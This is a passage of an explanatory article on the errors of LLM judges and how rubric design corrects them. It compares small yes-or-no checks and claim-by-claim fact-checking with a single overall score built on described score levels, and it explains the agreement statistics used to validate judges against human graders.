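# Rubric design and score anchors as a way to correct the errors of LLM judges

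## How an LLM judge grades and where it goes wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade text, most often the output of another language model. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, filter training data and supply the reward signal for training new models, and some education software uses them to score essays. Expert graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count the words a text shares with a reference answer, so they don't measure whether an argument is coherent. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM judges as a way to grade at the scale of those metrics with judgment closer to an expert's.

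LLM judges keep making the same mistakes, and researchers disagree about how many of them better instructions can fix without changing the model. Some want to break the grade into small checks. Others would keep a single overall score and focus on describing its levels. Still others think that improving the wording soon stops helping, and that the judge's scores need to be fitted to human scores.

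### What the judge receives and returns

Gu and colleagues write grading by an LLM judge as ℰ ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text to grade and C is everything around it, chiefly the prompt. The sign ⊕ means that x and C are combined into one input. The model P continues this input word by word, and a person or a program picks the verdict ℰ out of the continuation. The grade is therefore generated text and, like the model's other output, depends on the wording of C.

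An LLM judge usually receives a question, a response to it and a rubric, which is the written grading instructions. Sometimes it also receives a reference, meaning a trusted answer or source to compare the response with. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a rubric from the education researcher Susan Brookhart (2013), who says a rubric has "coherent sets of criteria" and descriptions of the levels of performance on them. The judge may give a number, a label or a yes or no, often with a sentence of explanation. In a pairwise set-up, it receives two responses and picks the better one.

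Suppose a shop wants to grade its help assistant's answers about returns. A judge prompt for the job might look like this:

| Part | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Task | Grade an answer from a shop's help assistant. Below are the customer's question, the answer and the shop's returns policy. |
| Criteria | (a) Correct: nothing in the answer contradicts the policy. (b) Complete: the answer covers every condition that applies to this customer. (c) Clear: the customer can tell what to do next. |
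| Steps | First list the conditions in the policy that apply. Then read the answer. Settle each criterion before going on to the next. |
| Score anchors | For each criterion: 2 = no fault; 1 = a fault that would not change what the customer does; 0 = a fault that would. |
| Aggregation rule | Add the three marks. |
| Output format | Return the three marks, the total and one sentence of explanation for each mark. |

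The score anchors describe what a response needs to earn each mark, and the aggregation rule combines several marks into one. Commercial prompts have much the same parts. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has slots for an instruction, criteria, a rating rubric, evaluation steps and worked examples, followed by the material to grade. Its sample rubric for summaries shows how easily anchors go wrong. Levels 5 and 4 both require a summary that follows instructions, sticks to the source, and is concise and fluent. Only the labels differ ("Very good" and "Good"), so the rubric gives the judge no basis for choosing between them. A faithful, fluent summary that is too long fits none of the five levels.

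The shop's prompt asks for a separate verdict on each criterion, and the verdicts are combined afterwards. Education researchers call this analytic scoring, and they distinguished it from holistic scoring long before LLM judges existed. With holistic scoring, the shop would ask for one mark from 1 to 5 that weighs all three criteria at once. Brookhart writes that holistic rubrics "describe the work by applying all the criteria at the same time", while analytic rubrics describe it on each criterion separately. Memorial University's *Types of Rubrics*, a guide for teachers that quotes Brookhart on holistic rubrics, recommends them where only the grade matters, but warns that it is hard to settle on one score when there are several criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a more detailed type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion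 is a single yes-or-no proposition. Claim-by-claim methods also split up the text and give each factual claim its own verdict.

### The recurring errors

An LLM judge may give a polite, well-organised reply a high mark for correctness even when it states the wrong refund period, because the judge's overall impression affects its score on every criterion. In human graders this is called the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 LLM judges for it on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, evaluating them much as a testing agency evaluates its examiners. The judges' sub-scores rose and fell together more than the quality of the essays could explain. But on the two English essay sets that allowed a like-for-like comparison with two trained humans, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human, though Sunkavalli regards that comparison as unsettled. In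 a separate test on six cheap models, scoring each criterion in its own call roughly halved the effect.

A lenient judge passes bad responses more often than it fails good ones. For example, it might accept "about two months" for a 30-day refund period. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measures leniency as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly pass a response. Ten models graded another model's answers to 600 hard questions, with the correct answers provided. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points and changing the model moved it by up to 56.1, while accuracy hardly changed. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore err in opposite directions. The average accuracy of 96.5% deserves some caution, because the correct grade for 553 of the 600 items was whatever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on. A mistake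 shared by nearly all of them would count as correct.

LLM judges can also be too harsh. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were harsher than the human graders on Brazilian exam essays, the harshest by 189 points out of 1,000. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that every LLM judge they tried scored below the human raters, on average, on six of seven collections of graded texts. An instruction to be strict would therefore correct some judges but make others less accurate.

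Scores also bunch at the top of the scale. A mediocre answer gets an 8 and a good one gets a 9, so it is hard to judge the quality of either from its score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had already preferred one, and had 12 models score each response separately. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response the higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, so more than 40% of pairs were tied. They attribute this to most responses looking strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

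Vague wording in a rubric also makes scores inconsistent. If the rubric asks only for a "clear" answer, the judge may mark down a long sentence in one call and accept it in the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call this rubric execution drift. The judge reinterprets the same rubric each time, and its reading shifts with the phrasing, the order of the criteria or the output format. When Girrbach and colleagues collected ten scores for each response, even the most consistent models matched their own most common score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50%. Random sampling also contributes to this variation. Girrbach and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, and Sunkavalli traced between 38 and 100% of such run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, to that setting. Rewording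 the rubric isolates the effect of language better. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of judges from harsh to mild stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but shifted considerably in English.

Judges also give credit for non-answers. Under the shop's prompt, "Please ring our support line" can score four marks out of six because it is clear and contradicts nothing in the returns policy.

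### Instructions, outputs and weights

Gu and colleagues sort the known remedies for these errors into three groups, according to what they change. One group changes the instructions, C in their formula, by adding criteria or steps, describing the score levels, or showing examples.

The simplest way to process a judge's outputs is to run it several times and average the scores. Girrbach and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which breaks many ties. If the model assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the response gets 4.4. Calibration uses examples with human grades to fit a mapping from the judge's raw output to the human scale. If the judge scores 100 points too low on those examples, calibration adds 100 points to its later scores.

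Another option is to retrain the judge, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. If the judge is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, one can change only its instructions and how its outputs are handled.

All of these fixes have drawbacks. Retraining the judge, known as fine-tuning, requires training data and access to the weights, and Gu and colleagues note that fine-tuned judges often do poorly outside the material they trained on. Prometheus, an open model trained specially for judging, failed altogether when Girrbach and colleagues asked it for scores in two unfamiliar formats. Averaging repeated calls makes a score steadier but not more correct; in Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Calibration requires human grades, and requires them again when the model changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores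 by 133 points out of 1,000 with the same rubric. New instructions also carry risk, since a small change of wording can change the verdicts.

People still tend to start by changing the judge's instructions. Editing a prompt takes little effort and takes effect on the next call, while fine-tuning requires assembling a dataset first. Many of the strongest models are also closed, so users can prompt them but cannot change their weights. And a teacher or a lawyer can read a rubric and dispute it, which nobody can do with a table of weights. *PReMISE* (2026) treats rubrics as editable specifications because changing the rubric changes what the same fixed judge measures. An edit meant to remove an error may therefore also change what the score measures, and only a comparison with human grades will reveal this.

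### How researchers test a judge

The basic test of an LLM judge is to compare its grades with people's grades of the same responses. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

Accuracy, or exact match, is the share of items on which the judge gives the human label. It misleads when one label dominates. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a check in which a judge agreed with the authors on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. The judge had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that were not. Macro F1 makes this failure visible because it counts a rare label as much as a common one. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, where F1 combines precision (how often the judge is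 right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds). On those 105 items, accuracy is 97%, but F1 is 0.99 for "faithful" and 0 for "unfaithful", so macro F1 is 0.49.

Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), corrects for chance agreement. Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that called everything faithful scores 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot replies, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. However, the paper's exact-match figure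 leaves out the items that people called a tie.

When nearly all items deserve the same label, chance agreement is so high that a few errors can sharply lower kappa. A kappa value therefore means little without the label counts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets were imbalanced by design.

Giving a 4 where people gave a 5 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa accounts for this by giving each disagreement a penalty of (i − j)² / (U − L)², where i and j are the two scores and U and L are the top and bottom of the scale. On a five-point scale, the penalty is 1/16 for a one-point miss, 4/16 for a two-point miss and 1 for a four-point miss. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total penalty expected by chance.

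Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and works for any number of graders and several kinds of scale. It is useful for checking how well human raters agree with each other before comparing a judge with them. The raters Vaugrante and Hagendorff hired reached an alpha of 0.86 on the sentiment of sentences but only 0.68 on their toxicity, so their toxicity ratings are a less reliable standard for a judge.

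Kendall's tau measures how closely a judge's ranking of responses matches the human ranking, regardless of the size of the scores. It is calculated by comparing the two rankings on every pair of responses, with an adjustment for ties; identical order gives 1 and reversed order gives −1. Huynh and colleagues chose it because LLM judges often compress or shift the scale, which lowers exact agreement even where the ranking is sound. However, tau cannot detect such a shift. A judge that marks every essay one point below the human score has a tau of 1, even though every mark is wrong. Ordinary correlation has the same limitation. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average marks differed by up to 219 points. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports the absolute error and the agreement on pass or fail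 alongside the correlations.

None of these measures tells anything about human standards if the comparison is between one judge and another. Suppose people pass responses 1 to 5 and fail 6 to 10, while two judges give these verdicts:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
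| Judge A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Judge B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The judges agree with each other on nine of the ten responses, a kappa of 0.62. Judge A agrees with people on seven. People pass half the responses and Judge A passes 80%, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.40. Judge B agrees with people on six, a kappa of 0.20. The judges' agreement with each other makes them look reliable, but both pass responses 6, 7 and 8, which people fail.

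Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern in real grading. They compared four automatic judges, three of them LLMs, with human raters on essays by learners of English. The judges' average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels. The human raters reached 0.50 among themselves. All four judges had received the same criterion texts. The researchers suggest one possible cause is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

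## The case for breaking the grade into small checks

Researchers who favour small checks think that many grading errors come from broad questions. To rate an answer's clarity from 1 to 5, for example, a judge must first decide what clarity means and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. These researchers would replace each broad question with several narrow ones, such as whether the answer gives a return deadline, which the judge can check just by looking for one. A fixed rule would then compute the final score.

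One argument for small checks is that a narrow question leaves less to interpret. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) contrast asking how well a sentence follows the rules of grammar with asking "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" They suspect that LLM judges disagree about 1-to-5 scores because a quality such as fluency combines several properties and the boundaries between scores are unclear.

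Small checks also show where a response went wrong. One puzzle in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark by Patel, Rezende and McClain, asks for the five turns that lead through a maze. The rubric has a criterion for each turn, and the verdicts show that models often get the first few right and then lose track of which way the character is facing. A single mark would hide this pattern. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly argues that when a judge assesses a response as a whole, the surrounding correct content obscures an isolated factual error.

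Small checks are also less exposed to the halo effect. A polite tone is unlikely to change the answer to "Does the reply give 30 days as the deadline?" Sunkavalli's test with a separate call for each criterion is consistent with this argument.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Fact-checking methods take the idea furthest, because they split up the response as well as the question. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about a faulty kettle and gets this reply: "You chose a great kettle! You can return it within 60 days, and because it is faulty we will refund the postage." The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and refunds postage only on faulty goods.

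| Step | Result for this reply |
|---|---|
| Extract the claims | "You can return it within 60 days" and "we will refund the postage". The compliment is an opinion, so it drops out. |
| Make each claim stand alone | "Customers can return a kettle to this shop within 60 days." "This shop refunds the postage on a faulty kettle." |
| Find evidence | The policy's paragraphs on deadlines and on postage. |
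| Give verdicts | The policy contradicts the first claim and supports the second. |
| Combine | One claim of two, or 50%. |

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this method to biographies written by language models. They wanted a unit smaller than the sentence, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Failing such a sentence outright ignores the part that is right, while graders may disagree about what counts as "partly supported". Their unit, the atomic fact, is a short sentence with one piece of information. The score of a response y is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source C supports:

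f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of atomic facts in y, and the sum adds 1 for each fact a that C supports. A model's score is the average of f over the prompts it responds to, so refusals don't count.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that C does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. The facts in a shop's advice do not matter equally, however, because a wrong deadline harms the customer more than a wrong colour.

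Human checkers gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. An automatic version of the check estimated such scores with an error below 2%. But the scores are averages over many biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies by searching the web for evidence on each claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how SAFE prepares for the search by using a model to extract claims, rewrite vague references and then drop claims that seem irrelevant. The paper's own system, VeriScore, extracts claims in one pass. The model receives one marked sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. VeriScore then uses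 each claim as a Google query and passes it only if the search results support every part of it.

VeriScore also changes the last step, because a response can reach 100% on FActScore by saying very little. It adopts a formula from SAFE that combines precision with recall. If a response makes n claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S / n, R = min(S / K, 1), F₁@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in models' responses to that kind of prompt. If K = 16, a response with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. Brief answers therefore lose marks even where brevity is right. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku because it wrote less, even though the evidence supported a larger share of its claims.

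### Where extraction goes wrong

Every later step depends on the list of claims, and Song and colleagues found several faults in the lists that FActScore and SAFE produce. FActScore's method leaves pronouns unresolved. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be checked with a search engine unless "His" is replaced with the actor's name. Both systems extract every claim, including ones that can't be checked, such as "I am 1000% better", or don't need to be, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE's relevance filter also wrongly discarded a castle's construction dates in an answer about castles.

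SAFE also splits sentences into too many claims. It turned one remark about Longwood House into four: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last two are false, the remark still scores 50%, and it counts four times as much as a sentence that yields one claim.

Three raters compared the claim lists that VeriScore and SAFE produced for 120 texts of eight kinds, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because Song and colleagues asked the raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what they designed VeriScore to produce. They also ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save money.

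Newer systems try to keep claims small without losing their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Reducing this to the population figure drops the date and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so one wrong detail, such as the year, fails all of it. TriQua stores a core fact with separate qualifiers and marks each separately, so a wrong year fails only one of three units. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, its scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error 4 to 10% smaller than VeriScore's. VeriFact (2025) instead repairs claims after splitting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses VeriFact's prompt, which resolves references, restores lost relations of time, cause and comparison, adds context, and then checks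 that each claim is verifiable.

Researchers disagree about whether rewriting claims so that each makes sense on its own needs a separate step. VeriScore does this while extracting the claims. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that an explicit step produced claims closer to human-written ones than letting the model do it implicitly, and that skipping it also hurt the results.

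Some relations can't be split into smaller checks. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A judge can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the relation, but makes a search less likely to find evidence for it.

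The extracting model may also correct the text as it splits it into claims. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes claims that contradict their source passage because the model substituted something it remembered. If the passage was wrong and the model remembered correctly, the error would disappear before anyone checked it, though the paper does not measure how often this changes a score. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* guards against this by having the model copy claims word for word. But copied claims can contain pronouns that are unclear without the surrounding text, so this safeguard conflicts with making claims stand alone.

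Claim extraction can be accurate on suitable material. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that only one misstated the response, while 13 made no sense without their context. The older pipelines are still used with newer models. For example, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore on GPT-5.4.

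### From claims to checklists

Checklists extend small checks to qualities other than factual accuracy by splitting the instruction's requirements instead of the response's text. For *InFoBench* (2024), Qin, Song and colleagues broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each one sentence long. A question about length gets a "no" if even one review is longer than one sentence. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

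Qin and colleagues tested the method on people first. Three experts graded responses to 50 instructions, once with a score from 1 to 5 and once with the checklist. Their agreement on which of two responses was better rose from 0.28 with the scores to 0.53 with the checklist, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two graders. The experts always gave the overall score first, so seeing the same responses a second time may explain part of the rise. GPT-4 answered the same questions and matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for paid crowd workers.

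Lee and colleagues built CheckEval to evaluate general qualities such as coherence and fluency. People first divide each quality into narrower parts and write a question for each part. They do this stage themselves because models tended to confuse the qualities, for example by putting questions about fluency under coherence. GPT-4o then adds more specific questions and variations, and a filter removes those that repeat each other, stray from the quality, or don't have "yes" as the good answer. The final score is the share of "yes" answers.

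TICK (2024), by Cook and colleagues, has a model write a new checklist for each instruction. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares this direct approach with one that also shows the model some candidate responses. The direct checklists read more naturally, but those written with candidate responses were more objective and separated the requirements more cleanly. *AutoChecklist* (2026) is a Python package with several methods for generating and scoring checklists.

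Current benchmarks often go back to criteria written by people. HealthBench (2025), by Arora and colleagues, grades medical responses against criteria written by experts, and Chen and colleagues class it with TICK as an atomic rubric. GIM, by Patel and colleagues, extends the approach to general reasoning. Of its 820 problems, 528 have their own rubric, with a median of six criteria. In one problem, a historian asks where and when a meeting took place and supplies a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead. The criteria require the response to note that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955, that the letter is probably not authentic, and that a historian cannot rely on the meeting having happened. Patel and colleagues also tried their rubrics on several judge models and rewrote criteria on which the judges repeatedly reported low confidence.

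### How to write a small check

GIM's guidelines pair bad criteria with better ones, and most of the advice comes down to four properties:

- **Clear.** The criterion names what to look for. "Uses a bullet-point list" replaces a demand for formatting that is easy to read.
- **Atomic.** It tests one thing. That Ares is the god of war and that he is the son of Zeus and Hera are two criteria.
- **Measurable.** It contains the expected answer, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is better than the same criterion without the number.
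- **Independent.** No two criteria grade the same information. "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" both do, so the second becomes "Larry was the killer".

The shop's rubric has a vague criterion of its own: "Clear: the customer can tell what to do next." Suppose customers must print a label from their account page, enclose the receipt and post the parcel within 30 days of delivery. The shop could then replace the criterion with these checks:

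1. The answer tells the customer to print the returns label from the account page.
2. The answer tells the customer to put the receipt in the parcel.
3. The answer gives 30 days from delivery as the deadline for posting.
4. The answer sets out the steps as a numbered list.

Two judges are much more likely to agree on these checks. But the first three overlap with the shop's criterion "Complete", so unless the shop removes that criterion, an answer loses marks twice for a missing step. The checks also cover only the parts of clarity that their author thought of, so an answer could pass all four and still confuse the customer, for instance by putting a long apology before the list.

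Even GIM's criteria do not always follow its rules. One problem asks for a paragraph explaining a difficulty in polymer chemistry to a coal miner, and its first criterion is "Avoids focusing on scientific basics or unnecessary detail." This combines two requirements, and the judge still has to decide which detail is unnecessary. Qualities that depend on the reader are harder to turn into small checks than a date or a word count.

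### Costs and predictions

Claim-by-claim checking is expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 evaluating 400 GPT-4o responses with VeriScore's original prompts, or about $2.60 per response. A checklist can be far cheaper because it needs no searches and one model call can cover several questions. Lee and colleagues paid $66 to grade 1,600 summaries with GPT-4 Turbo. Writing criteria by hand takes time, however. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours of work, including its rubric and reviews.

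Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, counted about 107 web searches per response for SAFE, 36 for FActScore and 19 for VeriScore, many of them returning the same pages. Their own system groups related claims and reuses evidence, which cuts the number to about three. But that system is a model trained for the task, so the result does not show that a frozen judge could do the same.

Their tests also show that a judge can be lenient even when the question is narrow. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set, and SAFE, with search, still accepted 64%. Zhang (2026) points out in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* that checking the claims in a response does not reveal what the response left out.

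If small checks work for the reasons their supporters give, judges should agree more when they use them. They did in CheckEval, where agreement among large models on summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.05 with 1-to-5 scores to 0.67 with the checklist. GIM's five judges also gave closely correlated scores, but the most lenient still scored 8.2 percentage points above the harshest, so small checks may not remove differences in leniency.

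Verdicts should also agree more with human ones, which is a harder test. In CheckEval, the correlation with human scores for summaries rose by less than 0.1 for nine of the 12 models. The benefit should be greatest when a response mixes right and wrong statements, and smallest for qualities of the whole text, such as the order of an argument. Scores on different criteria should be less correlated with each other. Small checks should also beat an overall score when both judges receive equally detailed instructions. If they don't, the improvement comes from the added detail, and a judge could get it without splitting the grade.

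## The case for one overall score with well-described levels

Researchers who favor one overall score agree that the instruction "Rate this answer from 1 to 5" alone gives the judge too little guidance. They propose describing what each score means and letting the judge weigh all aspects of the answer together.

One argument for a single overall score is that a reply's quality is not the sum of its parts. Suppose a reply explains clearly how to return a kettle and covers every condition, but gives the deadline as 60 days when the policy allows 30. Under the shop's original prompt, it gets 0 for correctness, 2 for completeness and 2 for clarity, a total of four out of six, even though a customer who follows it could lose the refund. Anyone reading the whole reply would see that the wrong deadline spoils the rest. Separate checks can also be too strict. If the customer has already mentioned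 putting the receipt in the parcel, a good reply can leave the receipt out, but it then fails the check for it. Weights and exceptions could fix both problems, but whoever writes the checklist would have to foresee them.

An overall score also requires only one call, which returns one number, while scoring each of the shop's three criteria in a separate call requires three.

### From rating nurses to rating chatbots

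Employers had trouble with undefined scores long before LLM judges existed. Supervisors who rate staff from "poor" to "excellent" can mean different things by the same word. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed marking the points of the scale with examples of behaviour. They worked with head nurses to collect examples of good and bad nursing, then asked other nurses to match each example to the quality it was meant to illustrate. They dropped examples that the nurses matched inconsistently or placed at very different points on the scale. The result became known as a behaviourally anchored rating scale.

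In *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, Sprecher (1965) developed anchored scales for engineers. He used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, to separate what was being rated into distinct components. Anchored scales therefore don't have to be holistic.

Plain labels can also distort ratings. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* reports that the usual sets of labels for job performance were more negative than people believed, which pushed ratings towards the high end of the scale. LLM judges' scores also cluster at the high end, though not necessarily for the same reason.

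Seungone Kim and colleagues introduced described levels to LLM judges in 2023 with Prometheus, a model they trained to grade by whatever rubric its prompt contains. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt used for Prometheus 2, the successor to that model. The prompt contains a question, a response, a reference answer that would score 5, one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a score.

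Specially trained judges have since lost their advantage. Girrbach and colleagues found that neither Prometheus 2 nor the newer Selene did better than general-purpose models such as Llama and Phi-4. The prompt format has outlasted the model, and most of the experiments below use a version of it or something similar. Behavioural anchors are also still used. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o scores transcribed feedback from 1 to 5 on six criteria, using a rubric based on a behaviourally anchored scale.

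### Writing a usable anchor

The table shows two versions of a 1-to-5 scale for the shop's answers about returning a kettle. As before, customers must print a label from their account page, enclose the receipt and post the parcel within 30 days.

| Score | Without anchors | With observable anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | The answer gives all the steps and the deadline, and contains no errors. The steps are in the order the customer must follow, with nothing in between. |
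| 4 | Good | The answer gives all the steps and the deadline, and contains no errors, but the steps are out of order or other material interrupts them. |
| 3 | Fair | The answer gives all the steps and the deadline, but gets some detail wrong without putting the refund at risk, such as the colour of the label. |
| 2 | Poor | The answer gives at least one step and contains no error that would put the refund at risk, but leaves out a step or the deadline. |
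| 1 | Very poor | The answer contains an error that would put the refund at risk, such as a 60-day deadline, or gives none of the steps. |

The reply with the 60-day deadline now gets the lowest score, however clear it is.

A usable anchor describes features that the judge can check in the response. Two judges may disagree about whether an answer is "good", but both can check whether it gives a deadline. *Beyond Recall* (2026), which tests how well a model predicts a person's documented behaviour, uses anchors like this. A refusal or an irrelevant answer gets 1, a wrong prediction 2, the right domain with the wrong outcome 3, the right general direction 4, and the specific outcome 5.

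Anchors also shouldn't overlap, though levels 4 and 5 do in Google Cloud's sample rubric. In the shop's table, each level above 2 rules out a fault that the level below allows, so no answer fits two descriptions.

The judge also needs a rule for responses that fall between levels. *Beyond Recall* leaves those boundaries to the judge. *VoirDire* (2026) includes a prompt for grading research papers from 1 to 10 that gives no descriptions for 2, 4, 7 and 9 but lets the judge use them for papers that fall between the neighbouring descriptions. Every level on the shop's scale has a description, but a judge may still be unsure whether an error puts the refund at risk. The shop could add "If in doubt, give the lower score", though this would make a harsh judge harsher.

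Observable anchors have drawbacks. The shop's anchors only work for questions about returns, so questions about repairs would need another set. They also make the overall score more like a checklist, because the judge has to look for each step before it can choose a level. The overall score still differs in how it combines the findings, since the level descriptions rank faults by seriousness while a simple sum counts them equally. For qualities such as wit or tact, observable anchors are as hard to write as small checks.

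### How much the descriptions help

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by removing parts of a Prometheus-style prompt. Their judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and their main material was BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with nine kinds of task and handwritten criteria for each question. In their prompt, the criteria consist of a general statement of what to grade and a description of each score from 1 to 5. Each judge scored every response five times, and the researchers compared the average with human scores:

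| The prompt contains | GPT-4o, correlation with people | Llama 3.1 70B, correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| A reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered performance more than removing the reference did, for both models. The criteria and the reference also partly substitute for each other. GPT-4o's performance fell by 0.075 without the criteria and by 0.028 without the reference, but by 0.179 without either. A judge without criteria can apparently infer some of what matters from the reference answer.

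GPT-4o's scores remained just as consistent without the criteria. Krippendorff's alpha across its five runs was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.909 without the criteria. A team that checked only whether its judge gave consistent scores across runs would have missed the loss of agreement with people.

This part of the experiment removed the general statement and the level descriptions together, so it doesn't measure the value of score anchors alone. In a second test, Yamauchi and colleagues kept the general statement and removed only some of the descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with people's scores, but it was only slightly higher than when all five were described. They conclude that the role of the middle descriptions needs rethinking.

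If that holds generally, anchors take much less work to write, since the author only has to describe the worst and best responses. But correlation stays the same when a judge scores every response too high or too low by the same amount, so the middle descriptions might matter more to someone who needs the exact level.

Asking the judge to write out its reasoning added almost nothing to the full prompt, with GPT-4o's correlation at 0.664 without reasoning and 0.666 with it. Reasoning helped more when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference, raising the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. It also helped when GPT-4o had criteria but no reference on EvalBiasBench, a set that includes deliberately misleading answers, raising the consistency of its scores from 0.647 to 0.869. On BIGGEN-Bench, averaging five scores was more useful, giving a correlation of 0.666 against 0.635 for a single run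 without random sampling. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several scores given without written reasoning.

Both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to today's judges. Llama lost more than GPT-4o with every removal, which may mean that stronger models can supply more of the missing standard themselves. If so, written criteria would help less now.

### What the choice of numbers does

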